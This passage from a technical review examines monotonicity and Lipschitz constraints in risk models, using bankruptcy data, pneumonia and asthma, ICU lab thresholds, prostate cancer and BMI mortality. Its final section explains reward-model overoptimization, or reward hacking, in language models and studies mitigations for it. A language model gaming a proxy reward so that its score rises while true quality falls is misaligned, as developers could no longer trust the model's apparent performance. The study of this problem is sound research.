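The Polish bankruptcy data are the one case where Koklev found that constraints with supposedly correct signs made predictions much worse. AUC fell by 2.0% to 2.9%, but the Brier score got about 13% worse in all three libraries. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for bankruptcy, 0 otherwise). AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so the probabilities can become less accurate without lowering it. A lender that sets interest rates from those probabilities would care more about the Brier score.

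Koklev suggests that 41 constraints restricted the model too much for a dataset of this size. That explanation is incomplete, because if all 41 were true, the target function would satisfy them and the best constrained model could be as good as the best unconstrained one. True constraints should also help most when data are scarce, because they rule out patterns that are only noise. The loss of AUC might come from the way the libraries enforce monotonicity, which restricts each tree as it grows, but false signs seem at least as likely a cause. Elsewhere in the paper, Koklev proposes re-examining constraints when they reduce performance about as much as reversed ones do, and here reversing every sign made the loss of AUC only 1.6 times as large.

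The list of constraints gives reasons for doubt. One requires risk to rise with the ratio of long-term liabilities to equity. This makes sense while equity is positive, but a company whose debts exceed its assets has negative equity, and so a negative ratio. The constraint then prevents the model from rating that company as riskier than an otherwise identical one with a positive ratio. Companies close to bankruptcy are the most likely to have negative equity.

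Other constraints resemble the one on bedrooms. One requires risk to fall as EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) rises relative to assets, and another requires the same for EBITDA, which adds back depreciation and amortization. Each is plausible alone, but with EBIT fixed, higher EBITDA just means more depreciation and amortization, and there's no obvious reason that should make a company safer.

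Some of the ratios can't change on their own. Net profit over assets equals net profit over sales times sales over assets, and all three are constrained inputs. If the first two are fixed and nonzero, the third can't change. A constraint on the third "with all other inputs fixed" therefore compares companies that could not both exist. The LHCb designers warned of a similar problem with inputs that always move together.

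### Checking the direction beforehand

Koklev recommends not constraining inputs whose effect may change direction, such as age, whose relation to default risk is often U-shaped. An analyst may constrain such an input if diagnostics support it. The main diagnostics are plots of how an unconstrained model's prediction for individual borrowers changes as that input varies.

This advice is sensible because such plots show the held-fixed effect, but they show the effect in the model, which may not match the real one. In the wildfire study, an unconstrained model's held-fixed effects pointed the wrong way about half the time because the inputs concerned were largely redundant. Redundancy is also why a false constraint barely lowers held-out accuracy, so the plots are least reliable where held-out accuracy is uninformative too. Plotting the raw data avoids the model but shows only the overall association,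 which *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) notes is all an analyst can observe directly when there are many inputs.

The raw data can also mislead where there are few cases. In the Taiwanese card data, *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) finds that the default rate rises with the length of the payment delay up to three months, then falls between three and four months. The paper still imposes an increasing constraint, for fairness and for accuracy on new cases. Long delays are rare, so the dip may be due to chance. In a group of 80 customers with a true default rate of 70%, for instance, the observed rate would typically be off by about five percentage points.

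The fairness argument holds whether or not the dip is real, because a lender that followed the dip would give some customers a better score for paying a month later. Like the LHCb physicists' wish to keep long-lived particles, the argument reflects a decision about how the model should behave. Held-out accuracy could hardly count against it anyway, since so few test customers are four months late that their scores barely affect the average.

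## Clinical risk scores: when treatment changes the observed relationship

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. A less accurate method produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

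The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the lower death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk on the case. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

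The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing a single weight. They could have corrected the networks too, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected them because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to score them as low risk, and they could have been sent home.

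Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more readable model to 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs. It again gave lower risks to patients with asthma. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues estimate that the odds of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and over 30% lower with past chest pain.

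### Two risks for the same patient

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose intensive care cuts every patient's risk of death by 60%.

| | No asthma | Asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without intensive care | 12% | 20% |
| Risk with intensive care | 4.8% | 8% |
| Share who receive intensive care | 10% | 90% |
| Observed risk | 11.3% | 9.2% |

Asthma raises the risk of death with or without intensive care, but patients with asthma still have 20% lower odds of death. This happens to match the estimate from the real data.

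A model that predicts a 9.2% risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma is right as long as hospitals keep treating them as before, so an insurer could use it to forecast deaths. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the original pneumonia model is correct for actuarial use but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. If a hospital sends patients with asthma home because 9.2% looks low, their risk rises to 20%, since they no longer get the care that the prediction assumed.

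The same thing can happen with a continuous input x, such as a blood test. Let $r_0(x)$ be the risk without treatment, $r_1(x)$ the risk with it, and p(x) the share of patients who receive it. If doctors decide on x alone, the observed risk is

$$m(x) = \big(1-p(x)\big)\,r_0(x) + p(x)\,r_1(x),$$

and its slope is

$$m' = (1-p)\,r_0' + p\,r_1' - p'\,(r_0-r_1).$$

The first two terms are positive if the risk rises with x both with and without treatment. The last term lowers the slope wherever treatment helps and doctors give it more often to sicker patients. If the treatment rate rises steeply enough with x, the observed risk falls as x rises, even though a higher x is bad for every patient.

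A monotonicity constraint in the medically correct direction doesn't recover the untreated risk. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma, and the analyst requires that asthma never lower the prediction. Because patients with asthma have a lower observed risk, the best permitted model predicts the overall average, 11.1%, for both groups. For patients with asthma, this is too high for the insurer and only a little over half the 20% untreated risk that matters when deciding whether to send them home.

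Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the asthma term, which has much the same effect as the constraint, or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. In the second case, the expert chooses the size of the increase, which may be impossible to estimate from the data. If every patient with asthma receives intensive care, the training data include no patients with asthma who went without it, so any estimate of their risk is an extrapolation. Caruana and colleagues note that randomizing care to measure this risk would usually be unethical.

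### Steps and dips at treatment thresholds

Doctors often start a treatment when a test result crosses a round number. If they all follow this rule strictly, p jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and the observed risk drops there by $r_0 - r_1$. A Lipschitz model can't reproduce that drop exactly, even if the treated and untreated risks both change gradually with the test result. If doctors follow the rule loosely, the observed risk falls gradually instead. Lengerich and colleagues produced both patterns in simulations and then looked for them in hospital records.

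APACHE II, a widely used score for intensive care patients, assigns a higher risk as creatinine rises. Creatinine is a waste product that accumulates in the blood when the kidneys fail. In records from intensive care units at a Boston hospital, however, the risk of death peaked at a creatinine level of about 3.5 milligrams per decilitre and then declined. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. Risk also rose as blood sodium exceeded the healthy range of 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre, but it began to fall at 150, where staff gave more water and electrolytes. Patients above 155 had a lower estimated risk than those at 145.

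Lengerich and colleagues also compared three versions of the Boston dataset, which together span about three decades. In the oldest, risk rose steeply as blood urea (another marker of kidney function) went from 20 to 35 milligrams per decilitre. That increase has since shrunk, as have jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60, while the decline in risk at high creatinine has grown stronger. Treatment changed over this period, and the mix of patients may have too, but human kidneys did not. So a monotonicity constraint that fits deaths in one decade may not fit deaths in the next.

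The match between treatment and risk is suggestive, but the data are observational, and Lengerich and colleagues say prospective studies would be needed to establish the cause. Some patients with very high creatinine may have long-standing kidney failure and be stable on dialysis, unlike patients whose kidneys have just failed. One of the paper's examples also fits the treatment explanation poorly, because risk in the pneumonia data rises sharply as systolic blood pressure falls below 80, whereas a helpful treatment that starts at 80 should make risk drop.

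Surprising dips can also have causes other than treatment. In the pneumonia model, estimated risk falls after age 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect mild overfitting, since few of the patients were over 95 and the error bars are wide enough to be consistent with a flat curve. In later slides, Caruana removes the dip by enforcing monotonicity in age. This is a good use of the constraint, because the data at those ages are too sparse to count against the ordinary belief that risk doesn't fall with age.

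### Nine constraints on a prostate cancer model

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) compared models that contradict doctors' experience with models constrained to agree with it, while varying how much the data left undetermined. The study used US records of 85,432 men who were diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005 and had surgery or radiotherapy. Boosted trees used 23 inputs to predict whether a man would be alive ten years after treatment, and about 75% were.

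To choose the constraints, the researchers asked five clinicians how each input should affect survival with the others fixed. When most of the clinicians agreed on a direction, the researchers discussed that input with their main clinical collaborator. They chose nine inputs for which an increase should never raise predicted survival: age, other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, the blood marker PSA, and two Gleason scores, which grade how abnormal the cancer cells look.

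Vallon and colleagues then used data from about 68,000 men to train models with and without the constraints. The unconstrained model contradicted the clinicians on the stage of the original tumour, PSA and the second Gleason score, both where patients were scarce and where they were plentiful. The paper gives these three inputs as examples and doesn't report how many of the nine showed contradictions or how often. The constraints removed the contradictions, and the AUC was 0.77 for both models.

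The plots behind this comparison show the average prediction at each value of an input, with that value assigned to every test patient. The average can move steadily in one direction while the predictions for some patients move in the other, so the plots may understate the disagreement. The constraint applies to every patient, except that it can't order patients whose value is missing, and tumour stage was missing for 30% of patients.

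Vallon and colleagues say the exact causes of such contradictions are hard to identify. They mention biased patient selection and noisy data, and they examine another possible contributor, *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that are equally accurate on held-out data but behave differently. They varied underspecification by changing the amount of training data from 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 samples of each size. The constrained models were more accurate with 100 or 200 patients, but both kinds of model performed about equally well with more data.

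The constrained and unconstrained models still made different predictions. The average gap was largest in the smallest samples, where two models' predictions can differ widely by chance alone. It shrank as the samples grew, then levelled off above zero, so training on thousands of patients did not bring the unconstrained model into agreement with the clinicians. The trees may still have been fitting noise, or some of the constraints may be false for these patients. We can't tell which from the models' equal accuracy, because a false constraint barely reduces accuracy when other inputs carry the same information.

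Reversing all nine constraints made the models significantly worse at every sample size. Vallon and colleagues take this as evidence that the constraints have to come from reliable knowledge. But one of the nine was age, which must strongly affect whether a man survives another ten years. Forcing the model to treat older men as lower-risk could explain most of the loss in performance, so the test is weak evidence for the constraints on tumour stage or PSA in particular.

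A true pattern in these records might differ from what clinicians expect for two reasons. The first is treatment, as in the pneumonia case. The inputs include the type of treatment, but not everything doctors did for a patient over ten years. The second is how the researchers selected patients. They excluded men last known to be alive less than ten years after treatment, but kept those who had died by then. If 25 of 100 men die and 20 of the survivors drop out of contact, the recorded death rate is 25 out of 80, or 31%, instead of 25%. If loss of contact varies with stage, the curve for stage will bend. Vallon and colleagues don't expect selection to affect their main results much, because they were comparing models, not building one for use. That's reasonable for the comparison, but it doesn't help show that the constraints are true.

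Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could recognize the constrained model. Six clinicians judged 216 patients between them. For each patient, they saw one chart per model, showing the five inputs that most influenced its prediction, and picked the better chart. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%), so they had no overall preference for it. Vallon and colleagues emphasize that clinicians chose it more often when the two models' explanations differed more. The odds rose by about 34% per unit of difference (p = 0.031). The test was hard because a chart for one patient doesn't show how the prediction would change if his cancer were more advanced.

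### Body mass index and mortality

Some risks are lowest in the middle of the range, so neither an increasing nor a decreasing constraint fits. The best-documented case is body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. *Body-mass index and all-cause mortality* (Global BMI Mortality Collaboration, 2016) combined 239 studies with 10.6 million participants. Its main analysis covered nearly 4 million people who had never smoked and had no known chronic disease at the start, excluding the first five years of follow-up. Mortality was lowest at a BMI between 20 and 25. Compared with people between 22.5 and 25, the death rate was 51% higher below 18.5 and 176% higher above 40.

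The exclusions matter because smoking and illness can both make people thinner and shorten their lives. In a crude analysis of all participants, underweight people had 1.82 times the death rate of people of normal weight, and overweight people had 0.95 times that rate, which made being overweight look slightly protective. After the researchers excluded smokers, people who were already ill and early deaths, the ratios were 1.47 and 1.11.

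Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining risk at low BMI comes from thinness itself. One approach, Mendelian randomization, uses inherited genetic variants that affect weight as a substitute for random assignment, since later illness can't change a person's genes. An early study of this kind, *Body mass index and all cause mortality in HUNT and UK Biobank*, found a J-shaped effect in Norwegian and British participants, with the lowest risk at a BMI of about 22 to 25.

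In *Body mass index and all-cause mortality in HUNT and UK biobank studies*, Burgess, Sun and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same cohorts with longer follow-up. The earlier method had assumed that the genetic variants shift everyone's BMI by the same amount, but in the British data the shift was seven times as large in the heaviest group as in the lightest. A method that doesn't need this assumption showed clear harm from higher BMI above 25, but showed harm from lower BMI only in some analyses and only below 20. In *Challenges in undertaking non-linear Mendelian randomization*, Wade, Hamilton and colleagues (2023) had already said they no longer had confidence in a J-shaped result of their own because of problems with such methods.

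European cohorts contain few thin people, which makes low BMI hard to study. Iona, Bragg and colleagues (2024), in *Conventional and genetic associations of BMI with major vascular and non-vascular disease*, used a Chinese cohort in which 13% had a BMI below 20. They conclude that the excess deaths at low BMI are probably not causal and may reflect undetected illness. The J shape is therefore a solid description of who dies, but only the rise at high BMI is well supported as an account of what would happen if people lost weight.

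Lengerich and colleagues searched hospital data only for curves that peak in the middle, because a dip in the middle usually marks a healthy range. The BMI curve has such a dip, but the crude analysis shows that bias can exaggerate one side of it, so the shape alone doesn't identify the cause.

### An increasing fit to a J-shaped risk

An analyst who knows that obesity is dangerous might require predicted mortality to increase with BMI over the whole range. They can work out by hand the best increasing fit, measured by squared error weighted by group size. Whenever a group's death rate is higher than the next group's, the analyst merges the two and uses their weighted average, repeating until no rate is higher than the next. Merging the two thinnest groups gives 1.26. That is above the next group's 1.00, so the merging continues, giving 1.07 and then 1.04. It stops there because the next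 group is at 1.07.

| BMI | Share of participants | Relative death rate | Best increasing fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–18.5 | 2.9% | 1.51 | 1.04 |
| 18.5–20 | 5.8% | 1.13 | 1.04 |
| 20–22.5 | 21.2% | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 22.5–25 | 27.2% | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 25–27.5 | 20.8% | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 27.5–30 | 10.9% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 30–35 | 8.4% | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 35–40 | 2.0% | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 40–60 | 0.8% | 2.76 | 2.76 |

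The true rate falls by a third between the thinnest group and the healthy range, but the fit is flat there, so it gives underweight people an excess risk of 4% when the true figure is 51%. The fit still accounts for 86% of the variation between the groups because so few participants are underweight.

The error is worse if the data include no thin people. Suppose the analyst has only the six groups above 22.5. Their death rates rise at every step, so the increasing fit matches them exactly. For someone with a BMI of 17, the constraint limits the prediction to 1.00 or less, but the true value is about 1.5.

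A Lipschitz limit without a monotonicity constraint would have been safer. If we treat each group as a point at its midpoint, the steepest slope among those six is about 0.1 per BMI unit. With L = 0.1, the envelope at a BMI of 16.75, the middle of the thinnest group, runs from 0.3 to 1.7, which is wide but contains the true value. Adding the monotonicity constraint lowers the upper limit to 1.00 and excludes the true value.

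### What to specify before imposing a sign

When a doctor says that a high value of some input is dangerous, the analyst needs to know for which outcome. In the Chinese cohort, new cases of ischaemic heart disease rose with BMI across the whole range from 17 to 34, while deaths from all causes were also higher at low BMI. *Association of BMI with overall and cause-specific mortality*, a study of 3.6 million British adults, found that deaths from injuries and other external causes were much more common at low BMI but barely more common at high BMI. Requiring predicted risk to increase with BMI could suit a model of heart disease, but it would be wrong for a model of fatal injuries built from the same records.

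The analyst also has to name the treatment policy. "Risk of death if sent home" and "risk of death under the care that hospitals gave in 1988" are different target functions, and asthma is associated with higher risk in the first and lower risk in the second. The same issue arises in Caruana and colleagues' model of 30-day hospital readmission, where a few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many patients with that many visits were on dialysis and saw hospital staff once or twice a week. A hospital that wants patients with asthma admitted could still require that asthma never lower a triage score, as the LHCb physicists did with displaced particles. It should then not read the score as a probability of death.

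Finally, a monotonicity constraint should apply only over the range where its direction is correct, and that range may depend on other inputs, such as age. The Global BMI Mortality Collaboration found the lowest risk at a BMI of 22 for people aged 35 to 49 and at 24 for those aged 70 to 89. Above 25, mortality rose with BMI in Europe, North America, east Asia, and Australia and New Zealand, which strongly supports an increasing constraint in that range. The relationship may still differ between populations. *Association between body mass index and mortality in the Korean elderly*, a study of about 75,600 people, found no significant difference in mortality between people with a BMI above 25 and those with a BMI between 23 and 25.

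The range also has to refer to real measurements. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of 0 because staff didn't measure it or assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues found high risk at 10 to 30 beats per minute and above 125. Constraining predicted risk to increase with the recorded rate would treat a normal pulse as the lowest possible one, and would prevent the model from rating a patient with 20 beats per minute as riskier than an otherwise identical patient with 130.

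## Reward models: when true quality falls beyond the fitted range

Mortality falls and then rises within the recorded range of body mass index, so the data can show that a curve that only rises is wrong. Other relationships rise throughout the data and fall only beyond it. Developers of language models face this problem when they train a model to give answers that people prefer.

A *reward model* is a network that scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, adjusting the network until the preferred responses tend to get higher scores. They then use the scores to improve a language model's responses. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n responses and the user receives the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, repeated updates to the language model make high-scoring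 responses more likely.

Both methods favour responses with unusually high scores. Such responses are rare in ordinary samples, so the reward model's training data contained few like them. Some are excellent, but others score highly only because of errors in the reward model. With enough optimization, the score can keep rising while true quality falls. Researchers call this *overoptimization* or reward hacking.

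### A larger model in place of the truth

Measuring the fall directly would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score as the measure of true quality.

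They measured the amount of optimization by the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the optimized model π and the starting model $\pi_0$. For a given prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where y runs over all possible responses. It is the average, over the optimized model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it depends only on n, through the formula log n − (n − 1)/n.

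Gao and colleagues used the square root, d = √KL, as the horizontal axis. With the gold score set to zero at the start, they found that its average followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{(best-of-n)},$$

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) \quad \text{(reinforcement learning)}.$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold-score curve bent downwards less.

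The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the gold scores well. But the extrapolation was modest in terms of d, which rose only from 2.4 to 3.2.

The curves describe averages over many prompts, and individual prompts don't always follow them. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and here it scored the pothole higher than the sponge.

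### Noise alone would not cause a fall

Suppose the proxy score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward of a response with proxy score c is then

$$c \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 2 is worth 1. Noise of this kind slows the improvement without reversing it.

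Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true quality to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. A monotonicity constraint on length would be consistent with all of that data, and it would guarantee that the model never lowered an answer's score for being too long.

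### Where the curves turn

To find each peak, set the slope to zero. For best-of-n,

$$R'(d) = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning,

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

When α and β are positive, both slopes decrease as d grows, so each curve has a single peak and falls after it. Doubling β halves the distance to the best-of-n peak. The reinforcement learning peak is far more sensitive to β. With α = 1, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 moves that peak from about d = 8,100 to about d = 55.

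Suppose the best-of-n formula holds with α = 1 and β = 0.1, and a developer has measured the true reward only up to d = 2. The reward rises throughout that range, reaching 1.6 at d = 2. It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, then falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and 0.9 at d = 9.

Suppose the developer uses these measurements to forecast the reward at larger d, assuming L = 1, with or without the assumption that reward increases with d. The envelopes, the ranges that these assumptions allow, are:

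| d | True reward | Envelope, L = 1 and increasing | Envelope, L = 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.6 to 4.6 | −1.4 to 4.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.6 to 8.6 | −5.4 to 8.6 |
| 20 | −20 | 1.6 to 19.6 | −16.4 to 19.6 |

At d = 9, the monotone envelope excludes the true value. The Lipschitz envelope contains it, but ranges from a gain of 7 to a loss of 7, which is too wide to guide a decision. A cautious developer could choose the d with the highest lower limit, but that is d = 2 for every positive L, so they would stay where they are and miss the better result at d = 5.

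By d = 20, true quality has fallen outside even the Lipschitz envelope. The curve steepens as it falls, and beyond d = 10 its slope is below −1, so the assumed L is too small there. The reinforcement learning formula has no finite L, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Gao and colleagues say the formula probably doesn't hold near that point.

Fitting a formula gives a narrower answer, but it depends heavily on which formula the developer picks. The reinforcement learning formula with α = 0.9 and β = 0.144 matches the true curve at d = 0, 1 and 2, and differs from it by only about 0.03 in between. Yet it predicts 5.2 at d = 9 and puts the peak at about d = 188. Small measurement errors can also change the forecast substantially. If the developer has the right formula and α but measures 1.7 instead of 1.6 at d = 2, the estimated peak moves from 5 to 6.7 and the forecast for d = 9 rises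 from 0.9 to 2.9.

(These constants make the arithmetic easy. With best-of-n, reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model, because each update builds on the last.)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the logarithmic formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

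### Rising, peaking or falling with more samples

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-n to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. They distinguish four patterns in true reward as n grows: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

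They also state a theorem that no other pattern is possible for best-of-n, whatever the true reward, as long as it is bounded and non-negative. If so, a developer who saw true reward start to fall after a rise would know that it never recovers. But the theorem is too general as stated. Suppose true quality is 1 for responses whose proxy scores lie between the 50th and 60th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The expected quality is then

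$$0.6^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n.$$

This rises from 0.10 at n = 1 to 0.11 at n = 2, falls to 0.014 at n = 12, and climbs to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The result does hold for best-of-n if true quality, plotted against the proxy score, changes direction at most once. That may often be reasonable, but it is another assumption about true quality at high scores.

HedgeTune, a method by Khalaf and colleagues, uses the single-peak property to find the n at which expected true reward stops rising. In their experiments, small proxies scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward rose and then fell, tuning n found the peak. When the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best choice was not to optimize at all. HedgeTune needs true scores for a sample of responses, including some with high proxy scores, where the fall occurs.

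A peak can also lie far beyond any practical test. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct responses are normally distributed with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong responses with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of n normal scores is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. If correct responses have the higher mean but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong score starts lower and grows faster. Setting the two expressions equal gives the point where it catches up:

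$$\log n^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}.$$

When the means differ by 1, n* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 270,000 if they differ by 0.2. Accuracy can start to fall well before n*. With the same difference in means, standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, and half of all responses correct, accuracy peaks within the first few hundred samples. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, it peaks at about n = 1 million, so a developer who tested up to n = 10,000 would see only improvement. In both cases, accuracy tends to zero as n grows.

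Yano and colleagues checked whether real scores look like this by applying several highly ranked reward models to 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but wrong ones often had larger variance, a combination that eventually makes accuracy fall.

They also propose a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct responses, and stops sampling once n passes the estimated n*. With a reward model especially prone to overoptimization, the rule beat ordinary best-of-n on the datasets where accuracy fell. But it relies on the higher-scoring group being the correct one and on the fitted distributions still holding beyond the scores already seen.

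### How far more data moves the peak

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the benefit. If true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then the average gain over the starting model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

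where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a response in the comparison data is also a candidate answer to a new prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more optimization doesn't raise the limit. The authors therefore recommend setting K close to log(pM).

In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled M comparisons for much smaller proxies, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and a line in log M explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With larger proxies and noise-free labels, √log M fit significantly better. Both functions grow slowly. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only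 40%.

New comparisons help in a different way if they come from the optimized model's own responses, because they extend the training support to where the model has moved. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect for reinforcement learning, assuming that α and β stay the same and that distances add up. If developers retrain the reward model in each of k rounds and cover a distance of d/k per round, the total gain is

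$$d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k),$$

which moves the peak k times further out. Gao and colleagues expected this formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization did shrink from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three.

### Error limits that do not use a slope

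The error bound in the first section used a Lipschitz constant and the distance to a training point. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead use how much more likely the selection method makes each response. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary responses from the starting model. Then:

1. The chance that a given response appears among n samples is at most n times its chance of appearing in one. Best-of-n therefore makes no response more than n times as likely as before.
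2. The mean squared error on the responses that best-of-n returns is then at most nε².
3. The average absolute error can't exceed the square root of the mean squared error, so it is at most ε√n.

This guarantee on error requires a value for ε but no assumption about how smoothly the true reward varies. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.5 for n = 25 and 1 for n = 100, which is no limit. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the shortfall from a good response does grow in proportion to √n, apart from logarithmic factors. They add that it may be impossible to know where the harm begins for a particular prompt.

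The alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has a separate setting that limits how much more likely any response can become. It rejects responses that score below a cutoff and accepts each of the others with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. Drawing more samples doesn't loosen the limit, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. True reward can still fall as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level.

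The results below give the percentage change in accuracy from the starting model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 responses per problem. The uncertainties are about one point.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
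| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The new method prevented the loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers used its best setting but did not tune n for best-of-n.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose the simpler rule of drawing n responses and choosing one at random from, say, the top 1%. Even with large n, this makes no response more than about 100 times as likely as in ordinary sampling. They measure success by win rate, the chance that the chosen response is better than an ordinary one. They prove that best-of-n is close to optimal by this measure if the developer picks a good n, and that the win-rate guarantee for their own rule doesn't worsen as n grows. The developer still has to choose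 the percentage, and the best choice depends on the reward model's unknown error.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that cautious safeguards can prevent a model from finding outstanding answers when the reward model is informative. One form of pessimism ranks each response by the lowest reward consistent with the data, which is similar to using the lower limit of an envelope. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case where this lowest reward is zero for both candidate responses, so the rule ranks them equally.

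A softer version of best-of-n draws a response at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on robot control with 75 candidate actions. The softer version helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety constraint violations.

### Constraints on the reward model itself

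These methods change how developers use the score without changing the reward model. There appears to be no published test of whether building a Lipschitz or monotonicity constraint into a language-model reward model delays or prevents the fall in true reward.

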